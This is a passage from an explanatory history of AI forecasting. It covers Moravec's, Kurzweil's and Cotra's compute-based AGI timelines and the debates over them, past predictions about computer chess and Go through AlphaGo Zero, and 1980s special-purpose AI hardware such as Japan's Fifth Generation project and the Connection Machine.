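Robots developed more slowly than Moravec predicted, and machine abilities came in a different order. *Rise of the Robots* predicted that by 2010 mobile machines as big as people would dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. In 2010 households could buy small robot vacuum cleaners, but not machines that could do all this. Moravec expected reasoning to come last, once robots had a good internal model of the physical world that reasoning programs could use. Instead, language models learned to solve difficult problems mainly from text, while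 robots still struggled with housework. This order does not fit his timetable, but it agrees with another of his claims, that seeing and moving are much harder for machines than reasoning.

Moravec was wrong to think that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of humans were already available. He concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap machines, but companies have spent far more than $20 million to train a single model. They could justify the cost because a trained model can serve millions of people at once. Moravec himself described this arrangement in 1998, when he suggested that large computers at a factory would process the training data and that manufacturers would copy the results into many cheaper robots.

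### Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and the range for the brain

Ray Kurzweil used the same method, but his estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he calculated in 2001 that matching a human brain would take 2×10¹⁶ operations a second, and that a $1,000 computer would provide them in 2023. He expected the same money to buy ten billion times a brain's computing power by 2049. The RTX 5080, released in 2025, performs about 1/350 of the operations he required. Counting lower-precision operations would bring it closer, but it would still fall well short. Besides starting from a higher estimate than Moravec, Kurzweil expected the price of computing to fall faster than it did.

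Yudkowsky recalls questioning Kurzweil about the later date at a talk around 2004. He asked why computing power would keep growing at the old rate for decades after machines could think as well as people, when those machines could work on chip design thousands of times faster. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of this faster research. Yudkowsky's point was that a trend produced by human engineers is a poor guide to what happens after machines replace them.

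In 2006 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, reached a date of about 2040 in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He argued from history rather than from the brain's computing power. The intervals between the most notable events seemed to be shrinking exponentially and would reach zero around that year. He also asked whether this pattern appeared only because people remember recent events in more detail. That doubt seems well founded, and a list of events someone chose as notable is much weaker evidence than a record of computer prices.

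Carlsmith's 2020 report shows how uncertain estimates of the brain's computing power remain. He estimated a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by counting the work done by neurons and synapses. He also compared parts of the brain with artificial systems that do similar jobs, and considered how much computation the brain's energy supply would allow. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry and electrical activity matters to the tasks the brain performs. With an 18-month doubling time, this range makes the date when computers match the brain uncertain by 20 years, even if the method is sound.

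### Cotra's biological anchors

All these estimates are of the compute needed to run a brain-like system. Training one usually takes far more compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much in order to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Her model estimates the compute required using several biological anchors, which are quantities taken from biology. One is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) comes to 10²⁴ operations. Another is all the computing done by animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution, which comes to more than 10⁴⁰ operations. A third is based on a neural network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

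The most important anchors estimated the computation needed to train a network that does about as much computing as a brain, using the methods of 2020. The total depends on how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well, which Cotra called the horizon. If the network performs 10¹⁵ operations for each second of experience and needs 10¹⁴ examples, training takes 10²⁹ operations when each example lasts a second, nearly 10³⁴ when each lasts a day, and about 3×10³⁶ when each lasts a year. Cotra used short, medium and long horizons because nobody knew which was right.

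She gave these brain-sized networks 65 per cent of the weight, the genome and evolution 10 per cent each, and a human lifetime 5 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much companies would be willing to spend, and how quickly better methods would reduce the compute needed (algorithmic progress). Together, these projections give the growth in effective compute. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reports that the model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

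### How the model had fared by 2026

Scott Alexander, who writes about science and forecasting, returned to the model four years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), arguing that most of Cotra's assumptions had held. AI had improved mainly through larger training runs in giant data centres, as she expected, and her estimates of spending and the price of computing had been close. But he no longer found a median date in the 2050s plausible. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

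Alexander's numbers come from earlier work. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model that allowed AI to speed up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox graded Davidson's model against measurements from Epoch AI, which showed effective compute growing by a factor of about 10.7 a year, rather than the factor of about 3.6 that Cotra and Davidson had assumed.

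Epoch's 10.7 combines yearly growth of 3.6 times in physical compute with methods that become 3.0 times as efficient each year. Cotra and Davidson's figure is also 3.6, but this is a coincidence because theirs includes better methods. They assumed that methods would improve only 1.3 times a year, which implies that physical compute would grow about 2.8 times a year. The table shows how much each mistake mattered. Alexander puts the distance to AGI in 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude, so the number of years needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

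| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute a year | Years to grow 10¹²-fold | Year reached from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| Epoch's physical compute, original algorithmic progress | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
| Original physical compute, Epoch's algorithmic progress | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Epoch's | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone accounts for nine of the ten years between the first row and the last. The first row gives 2042 rather than Cotra's 2052 because the table keeps growth constant, while she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became a noticeable share of the economy. Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's full model and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

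The figure for growth in physical compute agrees with what developers have built, since compute grew slightly more than fourfold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The figure for algorithmic progress is less certain, because researchers have to infer it by comparing how much compute old and new methods need for the same result.

Cotra had said she had studied this part of the model least. Her main source was a 2020 paper in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, much slower than Epoch's 3.0. She then assumed still slower progress for transformative AI, because it might need advances on several problems at once, and because researchers can improve directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system that nobody has built. Her reasoning was sensible, but it moved the estimate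 in the wrong direction. Alexander says later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had criticised Cotra early on for basing her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers. His main complaint, though, was that the whole model depended on the continuation of Moore's Law, the steady improvement of chips. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of compute. A range for each would have shown how much the date depended on them and given more weight to early dates.

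Some of the anchors now look doubtful too. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the 10²⁴ operations calculated above for a human lifetime, but did not produce transformative AI. So a lifetime's worth of compute was not enough with the methods of 2025, although it might be enough with a method not yet found.

Alexander also tests the horizons against measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Since systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, he concludes that the shortest horizon was wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because METR measures what a finished system can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long a system must wait for feedback during training. A model can learn from very short examples, such as predicting the next word, and still complete a task that takes hours. Alexander finds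 that the choice of horizon hardly changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

His claim that the corrected model does well is also weaker than it sounds, because he compares its date of 2030 with the field's current expectations, which rest partly on the same trends. AGI has no agreed arrival date, so nobody can yet say whether 2030 was a better forecast than 2052.

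### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021, before anyone knew about the error in algorithmic progress. He argues mainly that brains and machines need not use resources in the same way. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks this comparison seems absurd only because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how each uses computation, and he argues that this makes comparing their computing power look more reasonable than it is.

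Yudkowsky thought the date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. On this view, Moravec was answering the wrong question, however careful his chapters on the retina and chip manufacturing were. Yudkowsky thought a skilled enough designer could build a mind that uses less computation than the brain, partly because a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one but not the other way round.

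He also criticized his own record. In 1999, as a teenager, he had written that the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself far beyond human level was 2020.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, defended the method in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that compute for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI and its software had grown by only a few. He concluded that hardware explained more of the progress, on plausible ways of dividing the credit. He thought forecasters should also consider researchers' work and the passage of time, but should give most attention to whatever was changing fastest. He also argued that rapidly rising spending on compute made the next decade or so an especially likely time for AGI, and that Moravec's methods looked good for such a difficult problem.

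Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used Cotra's model to set rough bounds on the date and did not expect it to identify a particular year. Christiano asked which method was supposed to be better. A forecast can miss by twenty years and still be more accurate than the alternatives, and Yudkowsky had not shown that any other approach had a better record.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on AI safety, thought Shulman overstated the role of hardware. She asked whether ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 given enough compute, which it plainly could not. Mark Xu, another AI safety researcher, answered that each method improves with more compute only up to a point, and that new methods let the improvement continue. On this view, researchers find suitable methods fairly soon after the hardware for them appears, so compute can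 still determine how fast AI improves.

Kosoy replied that Xu's account might make the brain a reasonable upper limit, provided researchers could find a method as good as biology's, but that it did not justify estimating how much compute the methods of 2020 would need in a brain-sized network. Those methods might stop improving long before they reached human level, in which case a unit of compute in 2030 could not be meaningfully converted into units of 2020 compute. This is a serious problem for the idea of effective compute, which treats every improvement in method as equivalent to using the old methods with more compute.

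Later events have supported Shulman's view that compute is important. Developers have increased it enormously, and the resulting systems have improved fairly steadily. Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, but Alexander sees no sign of one by 2026. The nearest candidate is letting a model compute for longer before it answers, a practice that spread from 2024. Alexander thinks the change was too small to count, though one could also call it the kind of new method that a forecast based on training compute leaves out.

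Yudkowsky's criticism of the forecasts has held up better. The largest known error in Cotra's model was in algorithmic progress, a kind of growth in knowledge that Yudkowsky had said nobody could plot. He also expected AGI well before 2050, because he thought either existing methods would work sooner than Cotra expected or people would find better ones in the meantime. So far the evidence points to the first possibility, and many forecasters have since moved towards his timeline.

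As the comparison with 20 watts illustrates, matching the brain on some measure does not make a machine intelligent. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 10¹³ operations a second more than twenty years ago without becoming intelligent. But AI systems have improved as their training compute grew, while nobody has seen them improve because their power consumption came closer to 20 watts. Compute is therefore a useful guide to the direction and speed of progress, even if the brain is a poor guide to how much compute AGI will need.

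That amount is still unknown. Twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3 is about 10³⁵ operations with the methods of 2020. Kokotajlo reported in 2021 that Cotra gave even odds that this would be enough. At Epoch's rate, developers had covered about half of those orders of magnitude by 2026 and would cover the rest by about 2032. If AGI arrives much earlier or later than 2032 while effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, the target taken from biology will have been wrong.

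## Chess and Go: forecasts that were settled

Forecasts of AGI are hard to score because people disagree about what would count as AGI. Forecasts about chess and Go can be checked against match results. A computer beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, and another beat the best Go players in 2016 and 2017.

Forecasters who were wrong had usually misjudged how fast hardware would improve, assumed the wrong method, or concluded that no computer could play well because none could search every possible game.

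### Shannon's number

In chess a player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side creates roughly 1,000 possibilities. If each side makes 40 moves, there are 1,000 to the 40th power, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calculated that a machine checking one game every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (His figures actually give about 3×10¹⁰⁶ years.)

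Shannon concluded only that perfect play was impractical, and he described two ways to build a machine that played skilfully. The first was to examine every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and score the final positions. A queen might count for 9 points, a rook for 5 and a pawn for 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. Looking three moves ahead for each side would produce about a billion positions. Even at a million positions a second, a speed Shannon called "very optimistic", the machine would take over 16 minutes per move and still play weakly.

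His second method was to follow checks, captures and other forcing moves until the position became quiet, and ignore pointless lines. People seemed to do something similar. In an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, one chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon expected a computer using this method to play "a fairly strong game" at about human speed. But he advised against copying people too closely. Computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he thought they should rely more on calculation than people do.

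Shannon was right that exhaustive search was hopeless, and it was still hopeless in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion without it. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Even if it had checked whole games at that rate, it would have needed more than 10¹⁰⁴ years to check them all.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon (1998) recalled in a letter that they made the prediction at an operations research meeting and published it the next year.

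They based their forecast on the speed of research and on what computers could already do, rather than on hardware. In the passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), their examples included designing small electric motors and playing a fair game of draughts (checkers). In 1958 they wrote with their colleague J. C. Shaw that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed. According to Dreyfus, a Russian cyberneticist thought ten years was a conservative estimate.

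Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the champion. They had assumed the wrong method. They thought chess masters used rules of thumb to decide which moves to consider, and that programmers could discover these rules and write them down. Nobody found rules good enough to make up for slow machines. A forecaster who looked at speed would have been more cautious. Shannon had called a million positions a second "very optimistic", and chess machines did not pass that speed until the early 1990s.

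### What Dreyfus said about chess

Hubert Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in October 1960. He also wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Both statements were about the programs of the day. In a popular story, repeated in the chess.com article *MacHack Attack*, he instead claimed in 1965 that no program could beat even a ten-year-old.

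In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Seymour Papert, who arranged the game, describes the aftermath in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. A newsletter printed the moves with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus replied indignantly that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

That was a fair defence of the sentence, but Dreyfus's paper also predicted a limit. He classed chess and Go as activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and said of AI in general that "the boundary is near". He argued that a good player first notices that some part of the board looks promising or dangerous, and only then calculates particular moves. A program, in his view, has no such overall awareness, so it needs explicit definitions of what counts as promising or dangerous.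 But whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and whether either side can force checkmate, and these in turn depend on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus thought a program would play crudely if its definitions were simple, and get stuck in a loop if they were sufficiently refined.

Dreyfus's own defeat is weak evidence against this argument. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, describes him as simply a beginner. Deep Blue's victory thirty years later is much stronger evidence, because it shows how a program can avoid the loop. A program with a crude test for danger can search further ahead, and if a piece really is in danger, the search will often reach a position where the opponent has captured it. Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle calculate the whole game, but he did not consider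 that searching a small part of it might be enough to make crude judgements work.

In 1968, Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Dreyfus thought draughts was suitable for computers and chess was not, but Papert replied that the difference was one of degree. A player has about 7 legal moves in draughts and 30 in chess, so looking six moves ahead means considering about 118,000 sequences in draughts and 729 million in chess. A faster computer can handle the larger number.

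Dreyfus made a better prediction when he suggested that a chess player who left the detailed calculation to a machine would be a formidable opponent. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, teams of people and computers could beat computers playing alone.

### Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that within ten years a computer would be able to beat Levy. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet.

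According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977, because no program was good enough. He played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, which ran on a large mainframe. Some accounts say Levy won 4½–1½, but the game-by-game record on the Chessprogramming wiki gives 3½–1½, as he drew the first game, lost the fourth and won the other three.

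Levy won the bet. In 1973 he had written that he would still win if it were extended by ten years, and he was right, since no program beat him in a match until 1989. His longer-term forecasts were less accurate. He speculated that no program would earn the International Master title before 2000, and that a computer world champion belonged in science fiction. But in 1988 a machine called Deep Thought beat a grandmaster, a rank above International Master, in a tournament.

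Levy had based his pessimism on the lack of new ideas in computer chess over the previous two decades. He wrongly assumed that programs could not become much stronger without them. Many of the basic ideas were old, but they worked far better on faster machines.

### Deep Blue

Experts on a panel at a 1984 computing conference still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

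Feng-hsiung Hsu, who started the project that became Deep Blue, wanted to find out what more speed would do. Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original goals was to make a machine like Belle run a thousand times faster. Belle, built at Bell Labs, examined about 160,000 positions a second and had reached master strength in 1983. By 1997 Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, roughly 1,250 times as many as Belle. That May it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½.

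People who extrapolated from steady progress did well. The team that built Deep Blue planned early on to have a machine with 1,000 processors ready for Kasparov by 1992, five years before Deep Blue beat him. Ray Kurzweil, by his own account, predicted a computer champion by 1998 from how fast programs' ratings were rising.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) credited the victory to speed, but also to methods that searched critical lines more deeply, a complex formula for scoring positions and a database of grandmaster games. Later programs needed much less hardware, and in 2006 one running on a desktop computer beat the reigning world champion. But forecasters who relied on speed needed to assume only that deeper search would keep producing better chess, and it did.

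### Why Go looked hopeless

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. The first player has 361 possible moves. The average over a game is about 200, compared with 35 in chess, so the number of possible sequences grows much faster. (This average of possible moves per turn is called the branching factor.)

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) compared chess and Go. The table counts each player's turn as one move.

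| Search | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| 4 moves ahead | 1.5 million positions | 1.6 billion |
| 6 moves ahead | 1.8 billion | 64 trillion |
| 14 moves ahead | 4×10²¹ | 1.6×10³² |
| 14 moves ahead, after pruning | 50–60 billion | about 10¹⁶ |
| Time for the pruned search at Deep Blue's speed | 4–5 minutes | a year and a half |

Even with pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, searching 14 moves ahead takes nearly 200,000 times as long in Go as in chess.

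Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go enthusiast, told the newspaper that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". He said a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

Go programs were very weak in 1998. In Go, a stronger player can give a weaker one a handicap by letting them place extra stones before the game starts, usually no more than nine. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a game from that year in which the leading program, David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go, lost despite receiving 29.

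But the branching factor alone does not justify a forecast of a hundred years. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become 200,000 times faster in about 26 years, so a computer of about 2023 could have searched as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue did in chess. The argument also depended on the difficulty of scoring positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a useful rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, every stone is identical, and a single move can turn a large group of stones from an asset into a loss. Experts judge such positions by recognising patterns. Nobody knew how to write this skill into a formula, and without a way to score the final positions, a deeper search would be little help.

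Fotland therefore called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said that a program had to "play smart like a person". His own program used about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas to narrow the 200 or so possible moves to between 5 and 10. Adding this knowledge by hand was very slow, which helps explain why a forecast of a hundred years seemed reasonable.

Others expected calculation to succeed. ChessBase's *Forget chess* predicted that a "number-crunching brute force solution" would probably arrive before any breakthrough in imitating human intuition. In 2007 Hsu predicted that a brute-force machine could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years.

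### The last estimates before AlphaGo

From 2006, Go programs improved quickly through a method called Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays it out to the end in many fast, partly random games and counts its wins. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. The win count gave programs a rough score for a position without a formula written by an expert.

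By 2014 the best Go programs were playing at the level of strong amateurs. That year the German amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut played the program Crazy Stone without a handicap, and he lost the first game but won the match. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed that a program might beat a top professional without a handicap in perhaps ten years, though he said he disliked making predictions. Nick Bostrom gave the same figure that year, reasoning that programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year.

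According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first. Hut's forecast proved wrong in less than 19 years, and the win Coulom had expected in ten years came in two.

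### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo used neural networks to deal with both the number of moves and the difficulty of scoring. DeepMind's researchers trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the player's next move 57 per cent of the time. They then improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself. In matches, the original was better than the copy at suggesting moves to search, so AlphaGo used the original, which let it ignore most of the 200 possible moves.

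They trained a second network on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself. It learned to estimate which side would win from a given position, which provided the score that nobody had been able to write by hand. During a game, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead along the moves the original network suggested. It judged the resulting positions by combining the second network's estimate with the results of fast games played to the end.

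The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs. The version that beat Lee Sedol used 48 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Its networks selected and evaluated those positions much better, and each evaluation took far more arithmetic.

Hut and Fotland correctly predicted that ordinary search would not master Go, but they wrongly expected that people would have to work out the necessary knowledge and write it into the program. Hsu's date was almost exactly right, but he too assumed the wrong method. Computer speed was a good guide to progress in chess because programmers already had a usable way to score positions, but it was a poor guide in Go until programs could learn how to score them.

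### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and played against itself. A single network both suggested moves and estimated which player would win. The program trained this network to predict the moves its searches selected and the results of the games. As the network improved, so did the searches, which gave it better examples to learn from.

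After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs, while the older version used 48.

This was a large gain in efficiency during play, but training still needed a lot of hardware. In those three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. If a game lasted 200 moves and each move occupied a machine with 4 TPUs, one machine would have needed more than 12 years to play them all. Finishing in three days would have required about 1,500 machines, or 6,000 TPUs. In OpenAI's 2018 study of training compute, the longest-trained version of AlphaGo Zero used the most, about 300,000 times as much as a leading image-recognition system from 2012.

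AlphaGo Zero could use so few chips during play partly because it had done so much calculation beforehand. Even when it chose moves directly from its network, without looking ahead, its rating was only slightly below that of the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards for good results), drew a general conclusion from examples including chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more compute do better in the long run. He named search and learning as the two main methods of this kind.

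The history of Go fits this well. Fotland's 1,100 patterns lost their value once programs could learn their own, and DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, after which it became stronger than its predecessor. Chess fits less clearly, because Deep Blue combined an enormous search with extensive chess knowledge chosen by hand.

Critics objected that compute alone was not enough in any of these cases. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, arguing that people had put a great deal of ingenuity into designing the networks. DeepMind's tests support him. A newer type of network raised the program's rating by over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one raised it by about 600 more. A player should score about 97 per cent against an opponent rated 600 points lower. The processors of 1997 would have been far too slow to train AlphaGo Zero, but Fotland's program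 would not have beaten Lee Sedol even if it had run on 6,000 TPUs.

Sutton recommended algorithms that keep improving as compute grows, and he did not deny that new algorithms matter. His essay is therefore good advice about which methods to develop, but it does not help much in predicting when somebody will find the right algorithm.

### What board games can show about general intelligence

The success of computers at chess and Go disproves the claim that a digital computer cannot play well when there are too many possibilities to search. It also shows that a machine can succeed without human intuition at a task where experts thought it essential. The fact that people do some other task by intuition is therefore not enough to show that computers cannot do it.

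The victories in chess and Go do not show that the same machine could do anything else. The New York Times wrote in 1997 that victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. AlphaGo achieved that victory, but it could not play chess or read a newspaper. Shannon predicted in 1950 that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Many narrowed it, with some justification, since the machines were good at so little else.

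Board games also make learning unusually easy for a machine. The rules specify every legal move and who has won, so a program can practise without people, equipment or risk. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, while AlphaGo Zero played 27 times as many in three days. A program learning to run a business or care for a patient cannot practise under exact rules at that speed. Dreyfus recognised this difference when he contrasted chess with betting on horses, where nobody can list everything that might matter.

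Even within Go, a very strong program can have surprising weaknesses. In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a freely available program that plays better than any human. Their program learned to build a ring of stones that KataGo did not detect as a threat, and won more than 97 per cent of its games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

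## Machines built for AI, and the chips that neural networks used

Hsu designed Deep Blue's chips for one well-defined task, playing chess. In the 1980s, governments and companies had tried to build computers for artificial intelligence in general. They first had to decide what intelligence requires, so each project tested a belief about AI as well as a piece of engineering.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

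In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer. It called this the fifth generation, counting machines made from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors as the first four. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, did the research with engineers on loan from Japanese manufacturers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

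The planners assumed that an intelligent computer would reason logically from a large store of knowledge. In logic programming, people write facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. One rule might be that a mother's parents are grandparents, and another that a father's parents are. Given the facts about a family, the computer can find a child's grandparents. Each use of a rule counts as one logical inference. Different processors can try different rules at the same time, so the project's leaders saw logic as the link between AI and parallel hardware. Typical workstations performed about 100,000 inferences a second, and the planners wanted between 100 million and a billion.

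They reached the lower end of that range. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher whose 1983 book warned of the Japanese challenge, later evaluated the project with colleagues and put the speed at 150 million inferences a second. Bibel (1992) reported in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that in several cases speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors.

But the machines didn't lead to useful AI. Feigenbaum's evaluation found that ICOT's applications never got beyond demonstrations, and that manufacturers became disenchanted with a project that used only Prolog, a logic language outside the mainstream. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) says that most foreign researchers considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the government was offering the software free to anyone who wanted it,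 in a story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the head of the project, said that people were criticising it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

Parallel hardware also suited logic programming less well than the planners had hoped. In ICOT's parallel language, KL1, a program committed to one rule whose opening conditions held and dropped the alternatives. For example, a program looking for a child's grandparents that committed to the rule about the mother would never look for the father's parents. This made parallel work manageable but removed automatic search, one of the main attractions of logic programming.

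Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, thought that the ministry's decision to run the project for a fixed term with temporary staff made it largely impossible to get the most out of both the science and the industrial products. In a two-year follow-on project, ICOT moved KL1 to ordinary Unix workstations, so the language could run without the machines ICOT had built for it. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) compared that version with the special hardware in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*.

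Even a much faster inference machine would have done little to solve the problem Dreyfus had identified in symbolic AI, because people would still have had to write down the knowledge it used.

### Lisp machines

American AI researchers mostly programmed in Lisp, a language John McCarthy had designed for handling lists of symbols. In Lisp, the type of a value is often known only while the program is running, so before adding two values the program must check whether they are whole numbers, fractions or something that can't be added. An ordinary processor needed several instructions for this check. A Lisp machine stored each value's type in a few extra bits, and its circuits checked those bits while adding.

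Richard Greenblatt, who wrote Mac Hack VI, founded Lisp Machines, Inc. in 1979, and a rival, Symbolics, followed in 1980. Xerox and Texas Instruments also sold Lisp machines. The machines were pleasant to use and introduced features that later became common, but the whole industry had sold only about 7,000 of them by 1988. Greenblatt's company went bankrupt in 1987.

By then, customers could run Lisp on ordinary workstations. The company Lucid sold software for this. One of its leading figures, Scott Fahlman, had argued jointly with Hinton that AI needed radically new parallel computers.

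### The Connection Machine

Feldman had noted that most of a conventional computer is memory that sits idle until a processor uses it. Danny Hillis, a doctoral student at MIT, proposed to fix this inefficiency by giving every small piece of memory its own processor. The hundred-step constraint had suggested that the brain owed its speed to a similar arrangement. In 1983 Hillis and Sheryl Handler founded Thinking Machines Corporation to build his design.

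The first Connection Machine, the CM-1 of 1986, had up to 65,536 processors, 16 to a chip. Each handled one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps. All the processors carried out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data. The 4,096 chips formed a network in which a message could get from any chip to any other in at most 12 hops.

Hillis wanted the machine for AI. Each processor could store one concept, such as "elephant", with links to related concepts. To find a grey animal that lives in Africa, all the processors check at once whether their concepts are linked to "grey", then "animal", then "Africa". This takes three rounds whether there are a hundred concepts or 60,000.

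Many customers wanted to do scientific calculation instead, which was slow on one-bit processors. The CM-2 of 1987 therefore added arithmetic chips and reached 2.5 billion operations a second. The CM-5 of 1991 replaced the one-bit processors with SPARC chips, the kind used in Sun's workstations. Thinking Machines sold at least 70 computers and went out of business as a hardware maker in 1994.

### Why ordinary microprocessors overtook them

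Suppose a special processor does in one step what takes an ordinary processor five steps. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, they catch up in less than five years unless the special one improves too. A small company struggles to keep up because it has few customers to share the cost of each new design. A design that costs $50 million adds about $7,000 to the price of each of 7,000 Lisp machines, but only $10 to each of five million personal computers.

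Software made the disadvantage worse, because customers already had programs for ordinary machines, and each new program made those machines more useful. Anyone who bought a Connection Machine had to rewrite old programs to use its thousands of processors.

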